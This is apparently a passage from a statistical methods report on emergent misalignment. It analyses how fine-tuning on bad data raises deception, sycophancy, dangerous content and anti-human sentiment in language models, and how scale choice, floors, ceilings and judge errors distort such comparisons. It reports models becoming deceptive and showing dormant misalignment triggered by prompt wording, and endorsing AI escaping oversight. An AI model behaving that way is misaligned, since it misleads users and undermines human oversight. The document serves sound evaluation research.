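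*State-trace analysis: dissociable processes in a connectionist network?* reports simulations with a single small neural network. Changing the network's learning rate, which controls how much it adjusts after each example, produced results that did not fit on one curve. Researchers ordinarily interpret such results as evidence of more than one process.

The logistic shape is also an assumption, though experiments give it some support. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would make statements typical of traits such as psychopathy and narcissism, while steering it by adding a pattern associated with the trait to its internal activity. As they steered harder, the rate of trait-matching answers followed an S-shaped curve, and the log-odds rose in a nearly straight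 line. Examples of such answers in the prompt also added to the log-odds. An equation combining the two effects predicted the rates at steering strengths it had not been fitted to, with a correlation of 0.98.

The pattern did not hold when the steering was too strong, and steering had no clear effect on some other models. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also found mostly S-shaped curves across a range of models and traits. But the probability of an individual word often rose and then fell, even if it was related to the trait. A test that looks for one phrase could therefore show a decline while the behavior overall becomes more common. Both groups controlled the steering directly, and fine-tuning may not move a model along the same curve.

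### What the hypothesis rules out

With enough freedom to adjust *a*, *d* and the limits, a defender of the single-disposition explanation could fit it to many results. The number depends on what the defender agrees to hold fixed.

A study that measures two behaviors before and after fine-tuning produces four rates. If each behavior has its own difficulty and steepness, the equation can match any four rates in which both behaviors rise or both fall. A single dissociation in one model therefore cannot refute this version of the hypothesis unless the behaviors move in opposite directions.

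If both curves are equally steep and have no limits, the hypothesis makes the much riskier prediction that both behaviors change by the same amount in log-odds. Gemma-4-31B had headroom-normalized shifts of 0.425 in deception and 0.011 in sycophancy. Domingues and colleagues report deception base rates between 46% and 70%. If Gemma's was 60%, its shift would take it to 77%, a rise of 0.8 in log-odds. For the same rise to produce the observed shift in sycophancy, the sycophancy base rate would have to be about 0.9%.

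If the sycophancy base rate was 20%, however, the predicted shift would be about 0.20, which is 18 times the observed one. The hypothesis would then hold only if the deception curve were about 15 times as steep as the sycophancy curve. That exceeds the tenfold spread among individual prompts, and averaging over hundreds of prompts should make differences between behaviors smaller. These calculations are rough because the published shifts are averages over 13 datasets, but they show how much the result depends on the base rate.

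Adding models makes the test stricter, because each new model contributes two rates but only one new unknown, its value of *t*. The two difficulties and two steepnesses add four unknowns, and choosing a zero and a unit for *t* removes two. Three models therefore give six rates to explain with five adjustable numbers, so the hypothesis can fail even if the curves differ in steepness. If each behavior also has an unknown lower and upper limit, the test needs seven models.

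These are bare minimums. In one check, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used half of their models to pick the 25 steepest prompts in a benchmark of harmful requests. Without statistical safeguards, the steepness of those prompts in the other half of the models was only 28% of the original estimate.

A defender of the single-disposition account might also drop the assumption that the curves are logistic. Crossing scores still refute a single disposition as long as both curves rise with *t*. Kadlec and van Rooij show that crossing scores don't refute it if even one curve can both rise and fall.

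Even then, the hypothesis rules out some results. Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, consider plots of one measure against another. If the response curves stay fixed and only one quantity varies, all the points must lie on a single curve, whatever its shape. If the points fill an area, at least two quantities must vary. Dunn, Kalish and Newell (2014), in *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool*, answer an earlier critique by Ashby by arguing that state-trace analysis requires only assumptions about measurement that nearly everyone accepts. Ashby and Bamber maintain that the method can show how many quantities vary but not how many systems produce them. If so, a single *t* could represent several mechanisms that training always strengthens together.

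A defender could fit every possible pattern only by letting the response curves change freely from one model to the next. Training can change the curves, so nobody can forbid this assumption entirely. But a defender who claims the curves changed should have evidence other than the disputed rates, such as training data that target one of the behaviors or a measured loss of capability.

Estimating prompt difficulty before seeing any results also helps. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had GPT-4.1 read each test item and use a written rubric to estimate what range of a propensity it called for. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) builds on that method with further rubrics and annotated test items. If researchers rated deception and sycophancy prompts on a common scale this way, a defender could no longer choose the difficulties to suit the results.

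## Comparing behaviors that start from different base rates

Fine-tuning raised Gemma-4-31B's deception far more than its sycophancy when measured by the headroom-normalized shifts that Domingues and colleagues report. Other measures of the same changes shrink the gap considerably, and one removes it. Readers therefore need to know which scale the researchers used, and the assumptions behind it, to judge the claim.

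### Four ways to measure a rise

Let *p*₀ be the rate of a behavior before fine-tuning and *p*₁ the rate afterward. Each of the four common scales has a different criterion for when two behaviors are equally affected.

| Scale | Formula | Two behaviors count as equally affected if training... |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | *p*₁ − *p*₀ | adds the same number of percentage points to both |
| Ratio | *p*₁ / *p*₀ | multiplies both rates by the same factor |
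| Headroom-normalized shift | (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀) | spoils the same share of the answers that used to be acceptable |
| Log-odds difference | ln(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)) | moves both the same distance along equally steep logistic curves |

Medical researchers have argued for decades about whether to report effects as ratios or as differences. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, give the example of drugs for high blood pressure, which cut the risk of stroke by 40% both in patients whose risk was about 20% and in patients whose risk was 1.5%. The risk ratio is the same in both groups, but the risk falls by 8 percentage points in the first group and 0.6 in the second.

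Percentage-point differences and ratios can only increase so much when a behavior is already common. A behavior that starts at 80% cannot rise by 30 percentage points, and one that starts at 70% cannot double. The ratio also depends on whether researchers count misaligned or aligned answers. If misaligned answers go from 1% to 2%, they double, but aligned answers go from 99% to 98%, a relative drop of only about 1%. The log-odds difference is the same size whichever answers researchers count, and only its sign changes.

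The headroom-normalized shift equals one minus the survival ratio, (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀). Colnet and colleagues explain this ratio with an imaginary trial of Russian roulette. Each player has a one in six chance of being shot, regardless of health. Some players would have died of other causes during the trial anyway, so the game adds fewer deaths in a sick population than in a healthy one. The raw difference in death rates therefore varies with the population, but the headroom-normalized shift is always one sixth.

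The headroom-normalized shift would be a fair comparison if fine-tuning spoiled a fixed share of acceptable answers at random and never repaired a bad one. Under the response curve, however, a stronger disposition first produces the behavior on prompts that nearly produced it before. Suppose that training doubles the odds of every behavior, a rise of 0.69 in log-odds. The headroom-normalized shift is then *p*₀/(1 + *p*₀), where *p*₀ is the starting rate. A behavior that starts at 2.5% has a shift of 0.02, and one that starts at 70% has a shift of 0.41, even though the disposition grew equally in both.

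Comparing log-odds can lead to the opposite mistake, exaggerating the effect on rare behaviors. If fine-tuning gives each otherwise good answer a one in six chance of being spoiled, log-odds will rise by 2.2 for the behavior that starts at 2.5% and by only 0.25 for the one that starts at 70%.

Physics teachers have used the headroom formula since 1998, under the name normalized gain, to compare how much classes learn when they start with different test scores. In *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d*, Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) checked it against Cohen's d, which divides the gain by the spread of the scores. In data on 4,551 students from 89 courses, the two measures led to different conclusions about learning and equity, because normalized gain favored groups with high starting scores. Of the earlier studies they cite, one found no correlation between normalized gain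 and starting scores, and another found a bias toward groups with low starting scores. The formula was meant to remove the influence of the starting point, but it has not reliably done so.

Headroom normalization also treats rises and falls differently. A rise from 50% to 70% is a shift of 0.40, but the reverse is a shift of −0.67. Colnet and colleagues favor the survival ratio for treatments that only do harm and the ordinary ratio for treatments that only do good. By the same reasoning, headroom-normalized shifts are a poor choice for studying training that makes a misaligned behavior rarer.

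### Differences that depend on the scale

Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one factor depends on another. For example, if training raises deception more than sycophancy, there is an interaction between training and type of behavior. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, showed that many interactions exist only on a particular scale.

Loftus imagined a memory experiment in which people recall items after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions. The share of correct answers falls faster in the second condition, but this doesn't show that people forget faster in it, because the share of correct answers may not be proportional to the quality of the information in memory. He drew four curves that could relate the two and applied each to the same data. With two of them, people in the second condition lose more information. With the third, the losses are equal,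 and with the fourth, people in the first condition lose more.

If researchers know only that better information leads to more correct answers, they can trust an interaction only if it crosses over, meaning that the order of the conditions reverses. Knowing that the curve relating information to correct answers is S-shaped does not help unless they also know its exact shape, because an S-curve gets steeper in one part and flatter in another. The response curves for misaligned behaviors are probably S-shaped, but researchers rarely know more than that.

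Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call an interaction removable if some change of scale would make it disappear. Their example is a 100-kilometer drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 saves about 14, so the same increase in speed saves different amounts of time. When they reviewed a year of a journal on aging, they found 66 significant interactions and classified only four as nonremovable. They also asked 100 psychology students and academics to interpret made-up results, and only four recognized a removable interaction.

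Misaligned behaviors are harder to compare than the measurements Loftus considered. He assumed that one curve related the underlying quantity to every measurement, but each behavior may have its own curve. Suppose deception starts below sycophancy and ends above it. A single disposition could produce this crossover if deception has a steeper curve. Within one model, only behaviors that move in opposite directions clearly rule out this explanation, though it is almost as hard to explain this way why one behavior rises while another does not move at all.

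### The EMERGE benchmark

The shifts for Gemma-4-31B come from EMERGE, which is unusual in publishing enough detail for readers to redo the comparison on another scale. It has 3,202 test items, taken from established benchmarks and divided among eight behaviors:

- deception
- sycophancy
- hallucination
- discrimination
- dangerous content, such as instructions for crimes
- abusive or toxic content
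- anti-human sentiment, such as agreeing that AI should escape human oversight
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (CBRN)

Domingues and colleagues chose their eight models mainly by a rule fixed in advance. They took the most recent suitable release from each of four open-weight families, then added four more models to cover a range of sizes. The thirteen fine-tuning datasets include insecure code, wrong advice on subjects such as law, finance and car repair, and answers written to be evil, sycophantic or false. They fine-tuned each model once on each dataset using LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each fine-tuned model then answered every free-form prompt ten times.

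For twelve of the thirteen datasets, the researchers also trained a benign control on the same prompts with good answers. The control for the thirteenth, insecure code, was trained on secure code, mostly with different prompts. If an effect came from the prompts or from fine-tuning in general, the controls would show it too. The controls shifted by −0.023 on average, compared with 0.233 for the models trained on misaligned answers.

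To make sure they measured emergent effects, the researchers removed test items on the same subjects as the training data. If this left fewer than 100 items for a behavior, they dropped that behavior for that dataset. They scored the original model on the same remaining items. Two LLM judges rated the answers, using thresholds similar to those in the original work on emergent misalignment.

Base rates depend on how refusals are counted, which differs between behaviors. Refusing to give dangerous instructions is good behavior, so those refusals stay in the total, but a model that refuses a deception prompt has neither lied nor told the truth, so that refusal is excluded. If a model refuses half the deception prompts and lies on half of the rest, its deception rate is 50%, instead of the 25% it would be if refusals were counted.

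| Behavior | Base rates across the eight models | Average shift, misaligned data | Average shift, benign controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.401 to 0.703 | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| Hallucination | 0.181 to 0.457 | 0.254 | 0.029 |
| Discrimination | 0.020 to 0.174 | 0.236 | −0.007 |
| Anti-human sentiment | 0.000 to 0.006 | 0.232 | 0.002 |
| Abusive content | 0.002 to 0.054 | 0.213 | −0.001 |
| Dangerous content | 0.002 to 0.101 | 0.175 | −0.016 |
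| Sycophancy | 0.058 to 0.478 | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| CBRN | 0.022 to 0.086 | 0.042 | −0.021 |

The shifts are headroom-normalized. The paper's text gives the lowest base rate for deception as 0.46, but its table lists two Gemma models at about 0.40.

Deception has by far the highest base rates, partly because its prompts press the model to deny a fact that it knows or that the prompt supplies. It also has the largest average shift. Training may affect deception most, but the headroom formula would also tend to produce this result if all behaviors had moved equally in log-odds. Domingues and colleagues normalize to make behaviors comparable, and they warn that deception's shifts are relative to limited headroom.

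Averages over all the models also hide how much the models differ. The average shift across behaviors was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed (0.001), possibly because LoRA does not reach some parts of its unusual architecture. With so little change, its results cannot be used to test whether the behaviors shift together.

### Gemma-4-31B on four scales

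The base rates, rises and headroom-normalized shifts below are from Domingues and colleagues. The ratios and log-odds differences are this report's calculations from those averaged rates.

| Behavior | Base rate | Rise | Ratio | Headroom-normalized shift | Log-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.703 | 0.123 | 1.17 | 0.425 | 0.70 |
| Anti-human sentiment | 0.000 | 0.066 | over 130 | 0.066 | over 4.9 |
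| Abusive content | 0.054 | 0.043 | 1.80 | 0.046 | 0.63 |
| Dangerous content | 0.025 | 0.031 | 2.24 | 0.032 | 0.84 |
| Discrimination | 0.020 | 0.013 | 1.65 | 0.014 | 0.51 |
| Sycophancy | 0.058 | 0.011 | 1.19 | 0.011 | 0.19 |
| Hallucination | 0.227 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| CBRN | 0.037 | −0.001 | 0.97 | 0.000 | −0.03 |

Deception rose four times as much as dangerous content in percentage points, and 13 times as much after headroom normalization. In log-odds, dangerous content rose more, by about 0.84 compared with about 0.70 for deception. A researcher who saw only the normalized shifts would probably conclude that fine-tuning made this model deceptive but hardly more dangerous, while one who saw only the log-odds would conclude that both behaviors changed by about the same amount.

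The flip deserves little weight. If the base rate for dangerous content were 3.3% instead of 2.5%, the same rise in percentage points would give a log-odds difference of 0.70, equal to deception's. Each model also had only one training run per dataset. But the two log-odds differences are close enough that one disposition with equally steep response curves could account for both changes. The differences for abusive content and discrimination are similar, at 0.63 and 0.51, whereas on the headroom scale the four behaviors differ by a factor of 30.

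Deception and sycophancy are harder to reconcile. Their normalized shifts differ by a factor of almost 40, but their log-odds differences differ by a factor of less than 4. The rough calculation in the previous section used a sycophancy base rate of 20%, which required the deception curve to be 15 times as steep as the sycophancy curve to explain the gap. With the actual base rate of 5.8%, it would need to be only about four times as steep. Relative to its base rate, sycophancy rose slightly more than deception did. This dissociation may be real, but it is much weaker than the published shifts suggest.

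Log-odds are hard to use for anti-human sentiment because its base rate rounds to zero, and the log-odds of a rate of exactly zero are minus infinity. Statisticians usually avoid this by adding half an answer to each count. With roughly 4,000 answers, the log-odds difference would then be 6.3 if the original model gave no misaligned answers and 4.7 if it gave two. Both differences are far larger than deception's, which is evidence against a single disposition with equally steep curves. That evidence is limited, though, because two answers can change the difference so much.

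Averaging over datasets causes a further problem for log-odds. The raw difference between two average rates equals the average of the raw differences, but log-odds differences generally don't work this way. Suppose one dataset raised dangerous content from 2.5% to 42.8% and the other twelve had no effect. The average rate would still be 5.6%, as in the table, and the log-odds difference calculated from it would still be 0.84, but the average of the thirteen separate log-odds differences would be only 0.26. Researchers should calculate the log-odds difference for each dataset first and then average.

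### A gap that no scale removes

Hallucination started at 0.227 in the same model, which left room to move in either direction, but it rose by only 0.001. The 95% interval for the headroom-normalized shift runs from −0.005 to 0.009, and even the upper bound corresponds to a log-odds increase of only about 0.04. Deception's log-odds increase was more than 17 times as large. On all four scales, deception rose and hallucination essentially did not.

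Wagenmakers and colleagues call this pattern borderline nonremovable. No change of scale can turn a zero effect into a substantial one, but the conclusion depends on good evidence that the effect is close to zero. A nonsignificant change is not enough, especially if the rate is near its minimum or maximum. Here the interval is narrow and the rate is far from both limits.

The deception average covers all thirteen datasets, but the hallucination average covers only ten. In the other three, hallucination had too few remaining items or was itself the behavior being trained. Those three datasets contained the evil, sycophantic and false answers, and might have raised deception most. But a headroom-normalized shift cannot exceed 1, and even if deception had reached 1 on all three, its shift on the other ten would have to average at least 0.25 to produce the published figure of 0.425. Hallucination's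 shift on those ten averaged 0.001.

The choice of scale therefore does not explain the gap between deception and hallucination, but the shape of the response curves still might. If Gemma-4-31B gives false answers to these questions only when it lacks the knowledge, its hallucination rate may be at a floor and stay there until the underlying disposition becomes much stronger. This is consistent with what happened when Domingues and colleagues trained the models directly on false answers. Six of them had hallucination shifts between 0.48 and 0.995, but Gemma-4-31B's was 0.010. Only 23 test questions remained for that comparison, so it is a coarse check. But if direct training on false answers did not increase hallucination in this model, the lack of an increase after training on bad car-repair advice is weak evidence about what caused the deception.

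The benchmark also includes a crossover between two models. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B start from similar rates of deception (0.401 and 0.460) and of dangerous content (0.086 and 0.082). After fine-tuning, Gemma deceives more often than Llama (0.754 and 0.697) but gives dangerous content less often (0.164 and 0.339). Rescaling the rates cannot remove this reversal. If each behavior rises with a single underlying disposition, along the same curve in both models, that disposition cannot explain it either.

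These rates are averages over thirteen datasets, though, and averages can cross even when no individual pair does. Take the deception and sycophancy curves from the worked example, with difficulties of 1 and 5. If every dataset brings one model to a disposition of 3, it deceives 88% of the time and flatters 12% of the time. If half the datasets leave another model at 0 and half bring it to 7, it averages 63% deception and 44% flattery. The averages cross even though a single disposition determines both behaviors. To rule this out for Gemma and Llama, researchers would need to find the crossing within individual datasets.

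### Which scales to report

Papers should report the rates before and after training, along with the number of answers behind each. Readers can then calculate the change on any scale, which they cannot do from shifts alone. The most useful changes to report are the raw difference and the log-odds difference. The raw difference shows how many more misaligned answers users would see, so it is the right scale for estimating harm on the tested prompts. An extra 123 deceptive answers per thousand may matter more or less than an extra 31 dangerous ones, regardless of what caused either increase. The log-odds difference is better for investigating a shared disposition. Headroom-normalized shifts are also worth reporting for comparison with EMERGE. Ratios are mainly useful for rare behaviors, where they approximate the odds ratio.

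When different scales give different results about which behavior rose more, it is sensible to conclude that the result does not show a dissociation between dispositions. It may still be correct to say that deception rose by more percentage points, as long as this is not taken as a claim about dispositions. It would also be wrong to treat the log-odds as settling the matter in favor of one disposition. Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that finding no interaction on a logit scale does not make the results on other plausible scales less valid, and that there may be no single proper scale.

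Agreement among all four scales rules out only one explanation. The two behaviors may still differ in steepness, in their limits, or in how well the judge detects them. The size of the gap in log-odds shows how much their steepness would have to differ for a single disposition to explain both. The required difference is a factor of about four for deception and sycophancy in Gemma-4-31B, and at least 17 for deception and hallucination.

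Researchers can avoid much of the difficulty when designing a study by choosing test items so that both behaviors start at about the same rate, say 20%. Wagenmakers and colleagues recommend this kind of matching for comparing groups of people. When the starting rates match, each of the four scales depends only on the final rate, so all four rank the two behaviors in the same order.

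## Checking for floor and ceiling effects

Choosing test items so that both behaviors start at about 20% keeps their scores away from the ends of the scale. Most published tests were not built this way, and some behaviors score zero both before and after training. If sycophancy does, the test may have been too short, or its prompts too hard, to detect a change, but readers will probably conclude that training did not affect it.

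### How much a zero rules out

Surgeons face the same problem when they report a series of operations without a death. A complication that hasn't happened yet can still happen, so *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three. If an event has not occurred in *n* cases, and *n* is above 30, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*.

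If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* independent samples is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. Finding no sycophancy in 50 answers therefore rules out only rates above about 6%, while finding none in 400 rules out rates above about 0.75%.

The usual confidence interval, about two standard errors either side of the observed rate, is useless when no cases are observed, because the estimated standard error is then zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback also point out this problem in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*.

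If we know the response curve, we can turn a bound on a behavior's rate into a bound on the disposition behind it. In the worked example, the deception test had a difficulty of 1 and the sycophancy test a difficulty of 5. Seeing no sycophancy in 50 answers is compatible with a sycophancy rate of up to 6%. A model with that rate would have a disposition of about 2.2 and would deceive 78% of the time. If there were no sycophancy in 400 answers, a single disposition behind both behaviors could produce a deception rate of at most 29%. A model that deceived 62% of the time and showed no sycophancy in 400 answers would therefore be good evidence against a single disposition with those two curves.

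### Many answers to a few questions

The rule of three assumes independent samples, but researchers often sample many answers to the same few questions. If a question never brings out the behavior, asking it 50 times adds almost nothing to asking it once.

How much this matters depends on the claim. If the claim is only about those questions, repeated answers are independent and the rule works. If it is about how the model behaves in general, the questions are themselves a sample, and eight is a small one. Even if a researcher picked eight questions at random and collected enough answers to each to be sure that none brought out the behavior, up to 31% of all such questions could still bring it out.

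Survey statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of answers per question and *ρ*, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation that lies between questions. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers. If *ρ* is 0.2, then 400 answers to eight questions are equivalent to only about 37 independent answers, and the upper bound after seeing no cases rises from 0.75% to about 8%.

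Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how reusing templates to generate math problems affects the precision of a model's score. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when 100 problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, 95% confidence intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports standard errors more than three times as large on popular benchmarks after allowing for related questions. If standard errors triple, 400 related answers give about as much precision as 44 independent ones. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compares several kinds of interval for grouped questions, and only a Bayesian method that modeled the groups was accurate at every sample size.

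A test on which the model never misbehaves gives no information about *ρ*, because the answers do not vary. Qiu instead estimates *ρ* from other models. On a coding benchmark, results from ten earlier systems predicted how much a typical new system's score would vary, usually to within 3%. Misalignment researchers could similarly estimate *ρ* from models that do misbehave on the same questions, though *ρ* may differ in a model that rarely misbehaves.

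### Zero scores on the eight standard questions

Two of the datasets Domingues and colleagues used, insecure code and misaligned math examples, gave an average rate of 0.00 on the eight standard questions, even though the insecure code shifted discrimination by 0.18 and the math examples shifted deception by 0.31.

A single disposition could produce figures much like these, even though they look like a dissociation between broad misalignment and the other two behaviors. Discrimination started at about 9% on average, so a shift of 0.18 takes it to about 26%, a rise of 1.2 in log-odds. If the rate on the standard questions started at 0.1%, the same rise would take it to 0.34%. With ten answers per question, the number the researchers drew for their own prompts, the eight models would give 640 answers. About two would be misaligned, and the rate would round to 0.00. The deception shift is a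 smaller rise in log-odds, about 0.6, and would give only about one misaligned answer.

The starting rate of 0.1% is a guess, because the researchers did not ask the original models these questions. If the rate was actually 1%, a rise matching the one for discrimination would have produced about 20 misaligned answers, and a score of 0.00 would be evidence against a single disposition with equally steep curves.

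The floor may also help explain why models with identical rates on the standard questions often have such different profiles on the separate behaviors. Exact ties are especially likely at zero. If 51 of the 104 models scored zero, pairs among them would account for 1,275 of the 1,317 tied pairs, even though some of these models might be much more misaligned than others.

Zeros can also depend on how the prompts are worded. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 no more than about 2.1%. When the researchers added an instruction to write each answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data, the rates rose to 25.0% and 43.3%.

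The instruction may have made the questions easier, so that a weaker disposition was enough to produce misaligned answers. Or it may have activated an otherwise dormant disposition, which is closer to Dubiński and colleagues' interpretation. Either way, the low scores on the standard questions did not mean that fine-tuning had left the models unaffected.

### Internal changes at low doses

In one exploratory experiment, a researcher looked for internal changes in models whose answers still seemed normal. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B on sets of medical advice in which 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the advice was bad. They then gave the same prompts to each of these models and to a model trained only on good advice, and measured the cosine distance between their internal activity at one layer. Cosine distance is a measure of the angle between two patterns of activity.

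At a 5% dose, the activity shifted 28% as far as it did at the full dose, and at 10% it shifted 45% as far. But on 400 open-ended questions, LLM judges flagged a meaningful share of answers only at the full dose. An automated search for more revealing prompts lowered that threshold to a 50% dose. The researcher calls the conclusions exploratory because the models were small, the computing budget was minimal and the study used only one kind of bad data.

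Cosine distance measures how much the activity changed, not whether the change makes misbehavior more likely, so the 28% figure doesn't show that a 5% dose gave the models 28% of a misaligned disposition. Bad medical advice may also differ from good advice in tone or vocabulary, and learning those differences would change the activity too. Two models trained on different sets of good advice would probably drift apart as well, and the size of that drift would be a useful comparison. The 28% also depends on the scale, because for small changes cosine distance grows with the square of the angle, so 28% of the distance is about half of the angle.

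Wang and colleagues found a toxic persona feature that also became more active at a 5% dose. This feature is better evidence of a hidden disposition, because strengthening it causes misalignment. In their scores, mild misalignment appeared at a 25% dose for bad health advice and a 75% dose for insecure code.

They also found a floor effect when they reversed the process by training an insecure-code model further on secure code. After 35 steps, its main misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%. On a broader set of 179 prompts, however, some misaligned behaviors had not returned to their original levels even after 180 steps, so anyone relying on the main score would have wrongly concluded that the model had recovered completely.

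### How a ceiling can hide or create a dissociation

At the other end of the scale, Domingues and colleagues found that the five most misaligned models, which scored between 0.45 and 0.48 on the standard questions, had largely overlapping profiles, whereas profiles varied much more among models with lower scores. They suggest that this may be a ceiling effect, because badly misaligned models have less room to differ. That is plausible, but five models is a small sample, and their profiles might also be similar if most were versions of the same original model.

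A ceiling can hide a real dissociation. Suppose deception and sycophancy arise from separate dispositions. One model's log-odds are 6 for deception and 4 for sycophancy, and another model's are the reverse. The first model deceives 99.8% of the time and flatters 98.2%, and the second has these rates swapped. With 100 answers per behavior, a researcher probably couldn't tell the rates apart. If the log-odds were 1 and −1 instead, the rates would be 73% and 27%, and the double dissociation would be obvious, although the gap in log-odds is the same.

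A ceiling can also create a dissociation when there is only one disposition, particularly when a developer is trying to make a model safer. In the worked example, a single increase in the disposition raised sycophancy from 50% to 88% while deception stayed close to 100%. A developer who reversed that increase might well conclude that the treatment works for sycophancy but not for deception, and look for a second treatment when more of the first would have been enough.

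A judge's errors or gaps in a model's knowledge can limit the measured rate, so a floor can be above 0% and a ceiling below 100%. Evaluators cannot detect these limits from a single pair of rates.

### Comparing behaviors at several doses

A better approach is to measure both behaviors at several strengths of the same training or intervention:

1. Fine-tune copies of the model on datasets of the same size that contain different shares of misaligned examples, such as 0%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, with several training runs at each dose. If the intervention is steering, vary its strength, but stop before the answers become incoherent. Wang and colleagues allowed at most 10% incoherent answers.
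2. Plot the rate of each behavior against the dose, with confidence intervals.
3. Find the range of doses over which both behaviors can move. If the curves run from 0% to 100%, this is roughly where both rates are between 10% and 90%.
4. Compare the rises in log-odds within that range only.

If sycophancy starts to rise at a higher dose than deception and then climbs just as steeply, the obvious explanation is that one disposition drives both and the sycophancy prompts are harder. A single disposition is much less likely if both rates start at 30% and deception climbs to 80% while sycophancy does not change. But 30% could be a floor for sycophancy, so researchers should also train a copy of the model directly on sycophantic answers to check that the rate can rise.

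Domingues and colleagues ran this check, and their results weaken the evidence for a dissociation between deception and sycophancy in Gemma-4-31B. Training directly on sycophantic answers shifted this model's sycophancy by only 0.053, compared with 0.832 for Gemma-3-12B. These figures are imprecise because only 71 test questions remained for the comparison. But if even direct training barely shifts the model's sycophancy, the lack of a rise after other kinds of training is only weak evidence of a separate cause, as with hallucination in the same model.

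The number of answers needed depends heavily on the starting rate. The figures below are the numbers needed for an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.54 in log-odds at the 5% significance level.

| Rate before | Rate after | Independent answers needed at each dose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.17% | 42,000 |
| 1% | 1.7% | 4,200 |
| 20% | 30% | 290 |
| 50% | 63% | 220 |
| 90% | 94% | 750 |
| 98% | 98.8% | 3,600 |

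So a study with 300 answers per behavior could detect the rise from 20% but would almost certainly miss the same rise from 1%. Showing that one behavior rose more than another takes an even larger sample. If both start at 20% and only one rises to 30%, researchers need about 630 answers per behavior at each dose. They should then multiply that number by the design effect, though asking the same questions at every dose recovers some of the lost precision.

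Published dose experiments are often too small for this kind of comparison. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that datasets with 1% to 5% misaligned samples are enough to cause substantial dishonesty, with milder effects at lower doses. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares thresholds and concludes that Llama-3.1-8B becomes clearly more deceptive at about 30% misaligned data, and Qwen2.5-7B at only 2%.

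Their figures do not support such precise thresholds. Llama's deception rate was 25.7% with no misaligned data, 21.1% at a 5% dose, 30.6% at 30% and 26.7% at 50%. Judging by the percentages, each model had about 180 scored answers, so the rise from 25.7% to 30.6% is only about one standard error, and most of it disappeared at the next dose. Qwen's rise at a 2% dose, from 18.9% to 22.8%, is less than one standard error.

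More data will not always produce a smooth curve, because the dose of harmful training data does not directly measure a model's disposition to misbehave. Dubiński and colleagues found that the overall misalignment rate rose with the dose, in their case the share of insecure code, when prompts included the coding instruction. On some questions, though, the rate peaked at an intermediate dose and then fell. They trained six models at each of three key doses, and the confidence intervals for the peak and the low point did not overlap. Researchers should therefore use many questions per behavior and avoid drawing conclusions from the dose at which any single question first shows an effect.

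A smooth pair of curves from one dataset cannot show that two behaviors share a disposition, because training on it may strengthen two separate dispositions at once. A second dataset makes the test stronger. Suppose one model trained on bad medical advice and another trained on insecure code both deceive 50% of the time, but the first flatters 25% of the time and the second 60%. If the response curves are the same in both models, neither a single disposition nor a floor or ceiling effect can explain the difference in flattery.

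## Checking whether the judge detects each behavior equally well

Comparing flattery in two models only works if the judge recognizes it equally well in both. Comparing flattery with deception is harder, because each behavior usually has its own rubric, and a judge may apply one well and the other badly. If the judge detects most of the deception but little of the flattery, equal increases in the two behaviors will look like a dissociation.

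### How a judge's errors shrink a rise

Two numbers describe a judge that sorts answers into misaligned and acceptable. Sensitivity is the share of misaligned answers that it flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it leaves unflagged. In these terms, the judge equation from the worked model becomes

measured rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × *p*

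where *p* is the true rate. Now suppose fine-tuning changes *p* but leaves the judge's error rates alone. Subtracting the rate before from the rate after cancels the constant, so

measured change = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true change

Statisticians call the multiplier Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags misaligned and acceptable answers at the same rate.

Suppose a behavior really rises from 5% to 25%. Four judges would report the rise as follows.

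| Judge | Measured before | Measured after | Rise in percentage points | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 | 1.85 |
| Sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.99 | 5.5% | 23.3% | 17.8 | 1.66 |
| Sensitivity 0.3, specificity 0.99 | 2.5% | 8.3% | 5.8 | 1.28 |
| Sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.95 | 9.3% | 26.3% | 17.0 | 1.25 |

If the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for deception and 0.3 for sycophancy, an equal rise in both will look three times as large for deception. With 100 answers before and 100 after, a researcher would typically find a significant rise only in deception.

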